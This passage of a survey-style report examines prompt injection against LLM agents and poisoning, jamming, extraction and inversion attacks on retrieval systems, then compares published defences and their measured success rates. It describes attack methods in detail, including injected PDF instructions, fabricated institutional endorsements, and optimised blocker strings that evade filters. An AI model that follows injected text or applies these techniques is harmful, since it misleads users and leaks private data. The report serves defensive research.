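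Lanyado and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Lasso, call IdentityMesh a critical vulnerability. They describe three scenarios that show how the attack could work, but report no success rates. Their emphasis on multiple identities looks slightly misplaced. They say the attack needs a tool that reads, a tool that writes or sends, and malicious input. A single mailbox can supply all three, because it receives text from strangers, contains private messages and can send new ones. Additional tokens mainly increase how much an attacker can reach. Lanyado and colleagues recommend giving each agent a single identity, but concede that this wouldn't always help.

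### A valid token and an action nobody requested

The mailbox example leads to a more general argument, which SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, puts plainly. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden text in the PDF makes the agent change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential is valid and narrow, but nobody asked for either action. The argument has four premises:

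1. Authentication establishes that a genuine application is calling for a genuine user. Both are still genuine when injected text has misled the agent.
2. A scope such as `email.send`, as Surapani and colleagues note, does not encode the task, the recipient or any limit on the content.
3. The model chooses each call after reading the user's request along with text from other sources, so an outsider's text can change the choice.
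4. The service receives the token and the call, but not the text that led to the call.

An action the user requested and one they did not can reach the service as identical requests. A check that looks only at the token, the user and the scope cannot distinguish them, so it either blocks the legitimate request or allows the attack.

The first two premises describe how the credentials work and are hard to dispute. How far the third holds depends on the model. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank instructions by source makes them propose fewer unauthorised actions, but they regard this as a first filter because it doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. The fourth premise is a design choice, and Kale would change it by attaching a signed record of the user's request to every call. Somebody would still have to decide which actions a request covers, because software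 can't check a call against a goal such as "Triage these tickets" without first turning it into a list of permitted operations.

Injected calls usually differ from legitimate ones in some detail. If an employee asks an agent to send a chart to her manager, and an attacker's instructions tell it to send her messages to an outside address, software that examined the recipient could tell the two calls apart. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates the question of which tools an agent may use from whether it may make a particular call with particular values, which developers often treat as one question. The paper examines the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three restrict the available tools, but by default none compares a call's values with a policy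 before running it. A well-formed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account would go through unless the developer had added a check.

Such a check works well if the company can list the legitimate values in advance, as it can with payout accounts. Listing them is much harder for email, since employees have good reasons to write to new people. The check also misses attacks that use only permitted values. For example, if injected text makes the assistant send the manager a chart with false figures, the message passes the check because the employee named the manager as the recipient.

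### Permissions cut to the task

Identity checks can't recognise a misled agent, so the usual defence is to limit the harm it can do. If the employee asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant needs permission only to read mail. With access limited this way, the mail server refuses when a hostile message tells the assistant to forward something. If the client then asks her for permission to send mail, the request is a useful warning if she stops to think about it, because her task involves only reading.

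The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this only in part. Its guidance recommends starting with a small set of scopes and adding more as needed. But under the specification, a client that requests an additional scope should also request the ones it already has, so permissions accumulate. An assistant that emailed a chart in the morning may therefore still have permission to send mail when it summarises the inbox in the afternoon. And if a server's first refusal doesn't specify a scope, the client should request every scope the server lists as supported.

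Hartman proposes issuing a new credential for each step of an agent's task. In his example, an agent reads cloud metrics, queries a database, opens a ticket and posts to Slack. For the first step, it would receive a read-only token that expires after 60 seconds. Hartman reasons that an attacker who compromised the agent at that point couldn't reach the other three services, because their credentials wouldn't exist yet. That is true of an attacker who steals the token, but a misled agent can request the next credential, and granting it would be reasonable if the task includes posting to Slack. The protection depends on the issuer refusing requests that don't fit the task.

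Limits on an agent's access must also apply when it hands work to another agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user lets an agent summarise invoices from an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent passes this to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own permission was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment goes through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that this pattern also occurs in processes without AI, but describes LLM agents as especially susceptible because developers don't generally train models to question the authority behind a prompt. Model Context Protocol's roadmap lists narrower authority for sub-agents as work still to be done, and its maintainers write that authorisation currently "assumes a person with a browser at consent time".

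Some tasks need a dangerous combination of permissions even when a company grants only what the task requires. An assistant that answers customers' emails has to read messages from strangers, look up account records and send replies. Restricting it to replying to the sender doesn't help when the sender is the attacker. The company can instead let the assistant open only the account of the customer it is answering. An attacker could then extract at most one customer's data, provided the company has verified who sent the message.

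## Laboratory attacks on retrieval systems

To measure an attack on retrieval, researchers build a RAG system, insert the attacker's documents and count how often the answers change. They keep everything else the same, so they can attribute the change to the documents. But the result holds only for the corpus, retriever, model and questions they chose. The researchers also put the documents in the corpus themselves, so the success rates don't account for the chance that a real attacker would fail to do so.

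Most of these experiments use the Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO datasets. HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one article, and MS-MARCO pairs Bing searches with web pages. Researchers mostly pick questions with short factual answers, because software can then check whether a particular name or date appears in the response. Many requests that people make to an assistant at work don't have short factual answers.

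### Five texts per question

The main PoisonedRAG experiment used 100 questions from Natural Questions and a corpus of 2,681,468 clean passages. The retriever, Contriever, passed the five passages it ranked highest to Google's PaLM 2. For each question, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer, then added to the corpus five supporting texts written without knowledge of the retriever. PaLM 2 gave the invented answer 97% of the time. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO, whose corpora are two to three times larger. Before the attack, the system had answered 70% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, 80% on HotpotQA and 83% on MS-MARCO.

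In one comparison run, Zou and colleagues inserted only copies of the question. The copies filled all five places and pushed out the genuine evidence, but the invented answer appeared just 3% of the time, so losing the evidence was not enough to produce it. The false passages without the copied question succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, where only about half of them reached the prompt.

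An attack counts as a success here if the response contains the attacker's answer anywhere, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. When Zou and colleagues read the responses themselves, the success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose to 98% for PaLM 2, so the automatic scoring did not distort the result much. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. All eight date from 2023 or earlier, so these percentages do not describe current models.

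### One text per question

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 questions from Natural Questions. They found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so an attacker with five texts easily outnumbers the relevant passages.

CorruptRAG, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, inserts one text per question. Up to four ordinary passages stay in the prompt, so the text has to counter them. It names the correct answer, describes it as outdated and claims that newer data supports the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, which PoisonedRAG doesn't require. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as ordinary prose so that the false claim also affects related questions. Zhang and colleagues report that CorruptRAG succeeded more often than four earlier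 attacks on all three question sets.

CorruptRAG is hard to defend against because an honest correction, such as a page with a new hotel limit, also contradicts older pages and is presented as more recent.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, an attack that tries to make a single document more convincing than the others retrieved with it. AuthChain first lists the people, places and relations in the question. A language model then writes a passage and revises it until it covers all of them, and another step adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. With Contriever retrieving five passages per question and 100 questions per dataset, the attack succeeded on average 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. The averages cover six models, from GPT-3.5 to a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3,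 the only one released after 2024.

Better retrieval doesn't explain the result, because AuthChain's document reached the top five slightly less often than a single PoisonedRAG text on Natural Questions, for 94% of questions compared with 97%. The PoisonedRAG text changed the answer in only about 56% of cases, averaged over the same models.

Chang and colleagues also tested the endorsement separately. They took 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a wrong one. When three quarters of the documents in the prompt were correct, GPT-4o repeated the wrong answer 2.5% of the time. After the researchers added an institutional endorsement and a date to the false documents, it did so 46.1% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence about why poisoned documents change models' answers, though GPT-4o is from 2024 and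 newer models may respond differently.

Rewording the question barely affected AuthChain, but placing three rounds of related dialogue before the target question lowered the attack's success rate with GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions from 74% to 57%, perhaps because the dialogue contained support for the correct answer. Chang and colleagues did not test open-ended questions or private corpora.

A newer single-text attack, *ToxicRAG* (2026), had the highest success rate in eleven of twelve combinations of question set and model. Its lead over the best earlier attack was 5–9 percentage points on Natural Questions but at most 4 on MS-MARCO. The results come from single runs, with no claim of statistical significance. As with AuthChain, some rival attacks got their texts retrieved more often but changed fewer answers.

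### Text that reads like the rest of the corpus

A defender can look for poisoned documents by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Attacks that swap words to make the retriever more likely to select a document tend to leave strings of odd words, which have higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes an attack designed to avoid this. It starts from the passage that already ranks first for the target question. Software changes several words at a time to keep the passage's embedding close to the question's, and discards any version with a perplexity above 50. A language model then continues the passage with a sentence that states the false answer in the same style. The attacker needs the retriever's parameters to choose the words.

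Qian inserted one such document for each of 3,452 questions into a 361,000-passage subset of the Natural Questions corpus. The retriever was Contriever and the main model was Llama 2 7B. The documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, compared with 28.4 for clean passages, and a filter with a threshold of 50 caught 8.7% of them. The same filter caught 94.2% of the documents from Joint-GCG, an attack that changed more answers. Ten annotators found 22 of 150 SilentRetrieval documents suspicious, compared with 11 of 150 clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

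The attack succeeded 57.5% of the time when GPT-4 judged whether each response endorsed the false answer, and 68.9% of the time when success only required the response to contain that answer. For PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, the rates were 48.2% and 64.3%. These gaps are larger than those Zou and colleagues found, so success rates based on text matching, including AuthChain's, may be too high.

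An attacker may not need a method this elaborate. AuthChain's documents had a perplexity of 26.4 on Natural Questions, about the same as clean text, and creating them required no access to the retriever. The two studies report different perplexities for PoisonedRAG's texts, 74 in Chang and colleagues' measurements and 413 in Qian's, although both used GPT-2. Qian may have reproduced the word-swapping version of the attack, which would explain much of the difference.

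Qian's most useful result may be that the attack weakens only slowly as the corpus grows. A larger corpus tends to contain better passages, which a poisoned text must outrank. When the corpus grew 210-fold, from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the share of poisoned documents that reached the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the attack's success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. The four models in the study are all from before 2025, and Qian lists GPT-4 and Claude 3 as untested.

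### Systems that re-rank their results

Many production systems use a second model, a re-ranker, to sort what the retriever finds. The retriever compares separate embeddings of the question and the passage. The re-ranker processes both texts together, so it can detect that a passage doesn't fit the question. The re-ranker is too slow to run on millions of passages but fast enough for a hundred.

Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, showed that earlier attacks do much worse against systems that re-rank retrieved passages. They tested 500 questions per dataset, with five inserted texts per question. Contriever fetched 100 passages, a small re-ranker called MiniLM chose five, and Llama 3 8B answered. On Natural Questions, the re-ranker cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 72.6% to 34.8%. The success rate of CorruptRAG's template version fell from 85.8% to 3.0%,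 and that of plain prompt injection fell from 67.2% to 2.4%.

The re-ranker's results depended partly on how Yang and colleagues set it up. They trained it on clean examples from the same question sets. They also appended the target question to every candidate before re-ranking, which cancels the advantage of a poisoned text that already contains it. A company that installs an off-the-shelf re-ranker doesn't automatically get this training or the added question.

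They then built an attack for this setting in which a language model writes a passage that states the false answer in its first sentence, reads like an encyclopedia and stays on topic. This succeeded 63.0% of the time. An attacker who also has the re-ranker's parameters can change a few characters, about 1.3% of the text, to raise the passage's score, which increased the success rate to 72.2%. With one document instead of five, the attack succeeded on 58.6% of Natural Questions but only 31.6% of MS-MARCO. Replacing Contriever with BM25, an older method that matches words, reduced the five-document success rate on Natural Questions to 48.6%.

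Even without poisoned text, Llama 3 8B with the re-ranker answered only 37.4% of the Natural Questions correctly by the study's scoring. The strongest attack lowered that by 27 points, to 10.4%. In many of the other cases, the attacker replaced one wrong answer with another.

By now several groups have measured PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, and their results differ widely.

| Measured by | Texts per question | Model | Scoring | Success rate |
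|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2 | Text match | 97% |
| Yang and colleagues, no re-ranker | 5 | Llama 3 8B | Text match, first sentence | 72.6% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1 | Average of six models | Text match | 56% |
| Qian | 1 | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 as judge | 48.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, with re-ranker | 5 | Llama 3 8B | Text match, first sentence | 34.8% |

The 97% success rate is accurate for the conditions tested, but almost all of those conditions favoured the attacker. The rate falls by about half with one text and a stricter judge, and adding the re-ranker lowers it further.

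### Larger and newer models

Better models might resist false documents because they know more, or accept them because they follow context more faithfully. *InceptionRAG* (2026) found larger models more vulnerable to an attack that spreads a false conclusion across separate documents, which the model has to combine. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46.0% of the time with Llama 2 7B, 88.0% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 83.6% with Grok 4 Fast, a reasoning model from 2025. The paper attributes this to smaller models often failing to connect the documents.

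Those models differ in age and training as well as size. Yang and colleagues compared two sizes of the same model, Qwen 2.5, and got the opposite result. The success rate of their strongest attack fell from 83.4% at 7 billion parameters to 67.2% at 14 billion. Both findings may hold, because Yang and colleagues' attack asserts a falsehood, which a model with more knowledge can reject, while InceptionRAG depends on the model's ability to reason.

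The most recent models appear in *MemoryDojo* (2026), which tests poisoned agent memory. Agents save text in one session and retrieve it in later ones, so their memory works like a small corpus. The attacker plants an instruction in memory, and the attack succeeds if that instruction changes what the agent does in a later task. With the Letta memory system, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved the poisoned text in 72% of later tasks and met the attacker's goal in 46%. With GLM 5.3 Flash, it retrieved the text every time but met the goal in only 15%. With GPT-5.4 mini and another memory system, Graphiti, it retrieved the text in 38% of tasks and met the goal in 0.3%.

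The study tested all the models with the same poisoned texts, so an attacker who wrote new ones for GLM might do better. It also changed the model inside the memory system along with the agent, so it is hard to tell which change caused the results. Still, a high retrieval rate is clearly a poor predictor of the resulting harm.

### Blocking an answer

An attacker may only want to stop the system from answering. A business could do this to keep its bad reviews out of an AI summary, or an employee could do it to hide customer complaints. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming, and they call the text that causes it a blocker document. Jamming can be harder for users to notice than a false answer, because "I don't know" is a normal response and contains no claim to check.

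Like a PoisonedRAG text, a blocker begins with a copy of the target question. The rest has to stop the model from answering even though most of the prompt consists of clean passages. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of writing it:

- **An instruction** tells the model to ignore the other passages and refuse.
- **A passage written by GPT-4** suggests, for example, that details about the subject are scarce.
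- **An optimised string** starts as 50 meaningless tokens. Software picks a position at random, tries 32 replacement tokens there, puts each version to the RAG system and keeps the one whose response is closest to a refusal. It then repeats the process at another position.

The test used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, five retrieved passages per question, and six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A question counted as jammed only if the system had answered it before the attack. On Natural Questions, with Contriever as the retriever and a refusal citing lack of information as the target response, blockers containing an instruction jammed 73–87% of questions, depending on the model. Those containing an optimised string jammed 34–67%, and those written by GPT-4 jammed 20–53%. No blocker was retrieved for any other question in the test.

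The instruction takes little effort to write but works only on models that obey commands in retrieved text. The string doesn't depend on that, but finding it requires a lot of access. The search ran for 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 versions of the document, and the attacker must get each version into the index and question the system about it. This would be impractical in a product that updates its index once a day. The attacker could avoid the problem by preparing the string on a private copy of the system, but would need to know which model to copy, since strings made for one small model jammed at most 19% of questions on another.

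The models tested in these attacks are now out of date. Shafran and colleagues optimised some blockers directly against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and jammed 10%, 30% and 30% of questions respectively, but they used only ten questions. Models with higher safety scores were easier to jam, plausibly because they had learned to refuse more readily, and this finding could also apply to newer models.

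### Copying the corpus

In an extraction attack, a user of the system tries to obtain the text it retrieves, such as medical records or research that a company sells. This requires no poisoned document. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) divides an extraction query into text on some topic, which steers the retriever towards particular chunks, and a command to reproduce whatever the retriever returned. The attacker repeats the query with new topics, often taken from earlier responses, to reach chunks not yet retrieved.

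Since the command comes from the user, this isn't prompt injection, and training a model to distrust instructions in documents wouldn't stop it. Permissions can stop it, because if the retriever searches only documents that the user may open, extraction reveals nothing new. The attack is serious when a system lets outsiders ask questions about documents they aren't supposed to read in full.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six extraction attacks on four corpora, including emails from the energy company Enron. They allowed each attack 200 queries and averaged the results over three versions of the RAG system. Their main measure is the number of different chunks that leaked, divided by the maximum that 200 queries could retrieve. For example, if each query returns five chunks, the maximum is 1,000, so a score of 80% means that 800 different chunks leaked, not 80% of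 the corpus.

The PoR attack, which explores the corpus through keywords, scored 88.3% on the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash and 83.2% with GPT-5.1, but only 6.8% with DeepSeek-V3. Another attack, RAG-Thief, scored 64.4% with DeepSeek-V3 but only 3.3% with GPT-5.1. An attacker can try several methods, so the highest score for each model probably matters most.

The LeakDojo experiments also show where an attack fails. The score is roughly the product of two rates:

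$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{coverage} \times \text{compliance}$$

Coverage is the number of different chunks the queries retrieve, as a share of the maximum, and compliance is the share of queries for which the model copies out retrieved text. For PoR with GPT-5.1 on the Enron emails, coverage was 85.7% and compliance was 99.0%. Their product is 84.8%, close to the measured 83.2%. RAG-Thief's coverage was 57.6%, but compliance was only 4.0%. On a corpus of scientific abstracts, PoR's coverage dropped to 49.0% because its queries kept retrieving the same chunks.

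These results are much more current than those on blocker documents, since GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash date from late 2025. The results give little reason to expect that progress alone will solve the problem, because models that followed instructions better tended to leak more. The scoring measures close overlap with the original wording, so it may miss content that the model leaks in paraphrase.

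### Testing for a document and reading embeddings

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a document tries to find out whether it is in the corpus. The answer can be sensitive even if the text isn't secret, for example when the corpus belongs to a clinic and the document is about a particular patient. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG, describes this attack among others.

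To test whether a system can retrieve a particular document, the attacker asks a question that the system is unlikely to answer correctly without it, such as one about a figure in its third paragraph, or gives the first half of a passage and asks for the rest. A correct response suggests that the system retrieved the document, but the model may have seen it in training, or another document may contain the same figure. A sound test therefore repeats the procedure with similar documents known to be absent and reports the false alarm rate, the share of them wrongly classified as present. The success rate means little without this figure, because a test that classified every document as present would identify all those that are there.

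In embedding inversion, an attacker who has stolen the embeddings from a vector index, but not the text, tries to recover the text from them. Because similar texts have similar embeddings, an embedding contains a good deal of information about the words it was made from. If the attacker can run the same embedding model, they can embed millions of their own sentences and train a second model to reconstruct text from embeddings. They can then embed each reconstruction, compare the result with the stolen embedding and correct the wording until the two are close.

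An embedding has the same length whether it represents one sentence or a whole page, so exact wording should be easier to recover from short chunks. Many indexes store the text next to its embedding, so a thief who copies one gets the text without needing inversion. Inversion is a greater risk where a company keeps its documents in-house but sends the embeddings to an outside host, assuming they are unreadable.

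### What each attacker needs

| Attack | What the attacker knows | What the attacker inserts or does | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, Zou and colleagues | The question | Inserts five texts | A chosen answer |
| CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues | The question and its correct answer | Inserts one text | A chosen answer |
| AuthChain, Chang and colleagues | The question | Inserts one text | A chosen answer |
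| SilentRetrieval, Qian | The question, a top-ranked passage and the retriever's parameters | Inserts one text | A chosen answer, from a text that passes perplexity filters |
| Re-ranker attack, Yang and colleagues | The question and, for the stronger version, the re-ranker's parameters | Inserts one to five texts | A chosen answer despite re-ranking |
| Optimised blocker, Shafran and colleagues | The exact question | Inserts one text and edits it thousands of times while querying the system | No answer |
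| Extraction in LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues | The general topic of the corpus | Sends 200 queries | Copies of stored text |
| Membership test | The document in question | Sends queries | Whether the corpus contains it |
| Embedding inversion | The embedding model | Steals embeddings | An approximation of the text |

Attacks that change or block an answer all require the attacker to predict a question. That is easy for a travel policy, since somebody will certainly ask about the hotel limit, but much harder for a question that comes up only once. Keeping the system's components secret helps less than the table suggests, because an attacker can develop the attack on a component that anyone can download and then use it against a different one. SilentRetrieval documents that Qian prepared for Contriever still changed an average of 39% of answers in systems with five other retrievers. Yang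 and colleagues' texts for one re-ranker worked nearly as well on another, with a success rate of 65.8% instead of 72.8% on HotpotQA.

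## How well defences for retrieval work in experiments

A defence can restrict who adds documents, change how the retriever scores them, filter the results, or combine answers from separate passages. Each option has drawbacks, which may include discarding genuine documents or multiplying the number of model calls. Few studies measure everything a company would need to know. Most tests use the question sets and attacks described in the previous section, so they have the same limits.

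### Keeping poisoned documents out

None of these experiments measures how well restricting editing rights or having people review documents would keep an attacker's documents out of the corpus. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes vetting every document in a large or constantly changing corpus as impractical. That is true of the open web, but a company can easily restrict who edits internal documents such as its travel policy.

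Results from one experiment suggest that limiting the attacker to one document would have helped far more than the defence RobustRAG did. Wei and colleagues mixed texts from three attacks, including PoisonedRAG and AuthChain, and inserted between one and five per question. With no defence, Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer to 22% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset when one text was inserted and 64% when five were. With five texts, RobustRAG lowered the rate only to 58%.

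### Changing how the retriever scores documents

*RAGPart & RAGMask* describes two defences that act inside the retriever. RAGPart relies on the fact that a fragment of a document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole. In its main configuration it works as follows:

1. Software splits each document into five fragments and embeds each one.
2. It averages the embeddings of every possible group of three fragments. There are ten such groups, so each document gets ten embeddings.
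3. For each question it runs ten searches, one per group, and returns the documents that appear most often.

Averaging reduces the effect of the attacker's added words if they are in one or two fragments. RAGMask instead hides a few words at a time in each retrieved document. If hiding those words sharply lowers the document's similarity to the question, RAGMask deletes them and ranks the documents again.

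The test added text to irrelevant documents to make the retriever select them. With the Contriever retriever on the Natural Questions dataset, adding a copy of the question got such a document into the results 78% of the time. RAGPart cut this to 3% and RAGMask to 4%. But when there was no attack, the retriever found at least one relevant document for 78% of questions without a defence, 69% with RAGMask and 54% with RAGPart. The paper calls this loss minimal, which is hard to accept for RAGPart. On a set of financial questions, a gentler RAGMask setting avoided the loss, but 49% of attacks then succeeded instead of 7%.

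Neither RAGPart nor RAGMask needs extra calls to the answering model. RAGPart stores and searches ten times as many embeddings. RAGMask embeds each candidate again for every stretch of text it masks, so masking 20 candidates of 500 tokens, 10 tokens at a time, would take 1,000 encoder runs per question.

These experiments measured retrieval, not answers, and covered only documents that need added text to be retrieved. A document stating that the capital of France is Berlin is on topic, and the paper concedes that no defence at the retrieval stage can recognise it as false. This gap is serious because retrievers select many of PoisonedRAG's false passages even without the copied question.

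### Filtering what the retriever returns

An attacker who inserts several texts for one question usually repeats the same claim in each, so their embeddings lie close together. GuardRAG searches for such groups by retrieving ten passages instead of five, dropping near-duplicates and measuring the distance from each remaining passage to its nearest neighbour.

In one example, the question asks what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five poisoned passages say "World's Best Defender". Their nearest-neighbour distances run from 0.319 to 0.362, while the other five passages have distances of 0.611 or more. GuardRAG finds the largest gap in the sorted distances and sets its clustering threshold at the midpoint:

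$$\tau = \frac{0.362 + 0.611}{2} \approx 0.486$$

At this threshold the poisoned passages form one cluster and the other passages stay separate. GuardRAG then scores every cluster of three or more passages by multiplying together its relevance to the question, its size (on a logarithmic scale) and its compactness. It deletes the cluster with the highest score, and the model answers correctly from the remaining passages.

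On HotpotQA with Llama 2 13B and five poisoned passages, GuardRAG lowered attack success from 77% to 6% and raised accuracy from 30% to 88%. It took 7.7 seconds and 408 model tokens per question, compared with 12.0 seconds and 1,476 tokens for RobustRAG. Jiao and colleagues also tested GPT-5, which is much newer than most models in this literature. PoisonedRAG's standard attack succeeded 0–6% of the time with the filter on, but they don't report GPT-5's rate without the filter, so it isn't clear how much the filter reduced attack success.

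Genuine documents also agree with one another. GuardRAG's accuracy was 90% on clean retrieval (again reported without an undefended figure for comparison), but it fell to 72% when the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages. In another example, a question about which county a Pennsylvania town is in, the filter put five poisoned and four genuine passages in one cluster and deleted all nine. The model still named the right county, presumably from memory, so the scoring counted this as a success even though the system had discarded its evidence.

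TrustRAG also clusters passages by embedding, then checks how much wording they share and compares the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o on Natural Questions. TrustRAG cut attack success from 95% to zero with five PoisonedRAG texts, and raised accuracy on the clean corpus from 82% to 93%.

That apparent improvement without a drawback may be misleading, because GPT-4o answered 90% of the same questions with no documents. A defence that falls back on the model's memory will do well on such questions almost regardless of what is in the corpus, but that memory would not include a company's hotel limit. This is probably the biggest reason to doubt that results for TrustRAG, and for other defences that draw on the model's knowledge, carry over to private documents.

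A filter can also judge passages one at a time. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, by Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, proposes FilterRAG, which has a small model answer the question from each passage. FilterRAG then counts how often words similar to those in the question or the model's answer occur in the passage, and divides that count by the number of different words in the passage. Poisoned texts tend to be dense with these words, so FilterRAG discards passages that score 0.2 or more.

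In tests by Edemacu and colleagues with GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the defence reduced attack success from 93% to 9%. Accuracy was 82%, compared with 91% for an undefended system on a clean corpus. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4, lowering the score threshold to 0.1 cut accuracy from 84% to 62%, and raising it to 0.3 increased attack success from 9% to 20%. They tested only the PoisonedRAG attack and left the overhead of the extra model calls to future work. An attacker could probably lower a passage's score by padding it with unrelated words.

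### Combining answers from separate passages

RobustRAG's guarantee covers only attackers who control a minority of the passages, and the experimental results match this limit fairly closely. Jiao and colleagues tested it with Llama 2 13B on ten passages from HotpotQA. It cut attack success from 74% to 33% when three passages were poisoned, but only from 77% to 62% when five of the ten were.

RobustRAG can also lower accuracy when the corpus is clean. In Wei and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 79% to 56% on Natural Questions and from 55% to 43% on HotpotQA. Some loss is expected on HotpotQA because its questions draw on multiple articles, while RobustRAG reads each passage alone. It needs a model call for every passage and another to write the final answer. Both sets of results come from researchers proposing rival defences, who had less reason to tune RobustRAG carefully.

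### Layered systems

ShieldRAG, Wei and colleagues' own defence, combines filtering, separate answers and a further search:

1. It discards retrieved passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question, then has the model answer from each remaining passage separately.
2. For each of these candidate answers it rewrites the question and searches again, excluding the passages that produced the candidates.
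3. The model extracts well-supported claims from the new passages, writes down what it already knows about the question, and answers from both.

If all five original passages survive the filter, these steps take 13 model calls instead of one. The table gives results on 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset with Llama 3.1 8B and texts from the three mixed attacks.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean corpus | Attack success, one text | Attack success, five texts |
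|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 22% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 56% | 15% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 76% | 3% | 13% |
| ShieldRAG | 87% | 3% | 5% |

Much of the protection comes from excluding the original passages from the second search. When Wei and colleagues let the second search return them, attack success with five inserted texts rose from 5% to 19%. But they never inserted more than five texts per question, and the first search returns five, so an attacker who inserted ten would have others that the second search could return. Removing the step in which the model writes down its own knowledge raised attack success from 5% to 14%. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of these questions without documents, so the doubt about TrustRAG applies here too.

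Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combine a retriever trained to rank poisoned rewrites below the originals with a filter that tests each passage's influence on the answer. The filter generates an answer from all the passages, then another with each passage left out in turn. Passage $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda\,\max(0, \Delta H_i)$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the passage, $\Delta H_i$ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is removed, and $\lambda$ is a weight, set to 0.5. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers again.

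When 10% of the Natural Questions examples were poisoned, training the retriever lowered attack success from 10.1% to 7.2%, and adding the filter lowered it to zero. At that level of poisoning, the filter barely changed how often the right document reached the top five (31.9% before, 31.4% after), but at 30% poisoning the rate fell from 31.8% to 27.4%. Kumar and colleagues count six model calls per question when there are five passages.

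The zero successes are limited evidence that the filter works, because the attack rarely succeeded even without it and some test conditions had as few as 33 questions open to attack. No successes in 33 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. Kumar and colleagues did not test PoisonedRAG, and they acknowledge that the filter can't detect several poisoned passages making the same claim, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

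### Prevented and introduced answers

A defence changes many answers, and some changes can favour the attacker. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested for changes both for and against the attacker. They collected four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They kept the question, the attacker's target answer, the model and its settings the same across all four.

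On poisoned retrieval, prevention $P$ is the share of all questions where the defence turns an answer that counts as the attacker's target into one that doesn't. Introduction $J$ is the share where it does the reverse. The net reduction is

$$N = P - J$$

Comparing the ordinary attack success rate before and after a defence also gives $N$, but not the two figures that make it up. Counting blocked attacks gives only $P$.

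Dahal and Xiong ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Contriever retrieved five passages and Llama 3 8B answered. They tested TrustRAG, RobustRAG's keyword method and a simple instruction telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. They scored each answer by string matching, which checks whether the target appears anywhere in the text, and also had GPT-4o mini judge whether the answer endorsed the target. The results for HotpotQA with one poisoned passage per question were:

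| Defence | Prevented (string match) | Introduced (string match) | Answers containing the target | Answers endorsing the target (model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60 | 35 |
| RobustRAG keywords | 15 | 15 | 60 | 34 |
| Cautious instruction | 7 | 19 | 72 | 61 |
| TrustRAG | 20 | 20 | 60 | 11 |

TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20 others when answers were scored by string matching, for no net change. When the judge scored them, it cut endorsements from 35 to 11. The results differ because string matching also counts an answer that mentions the target only to reject it, for example by saying that one document names the wrong person and the others contradict it. TrustRAG's answers are prone to this error because they are long, with a median of about 170 words in a separate test on clean questions.

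Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers in which TrustRAG had changed the string-matching result. TrustRAG appeared to prevent a successful attack in 20 pairs, and had really done so in 16. It appeared to introduce one in the other 20, but had really done so in only six. In the remaining 14, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore helped, but it also caused six real failures that would not appear in a count of blocked attacks.

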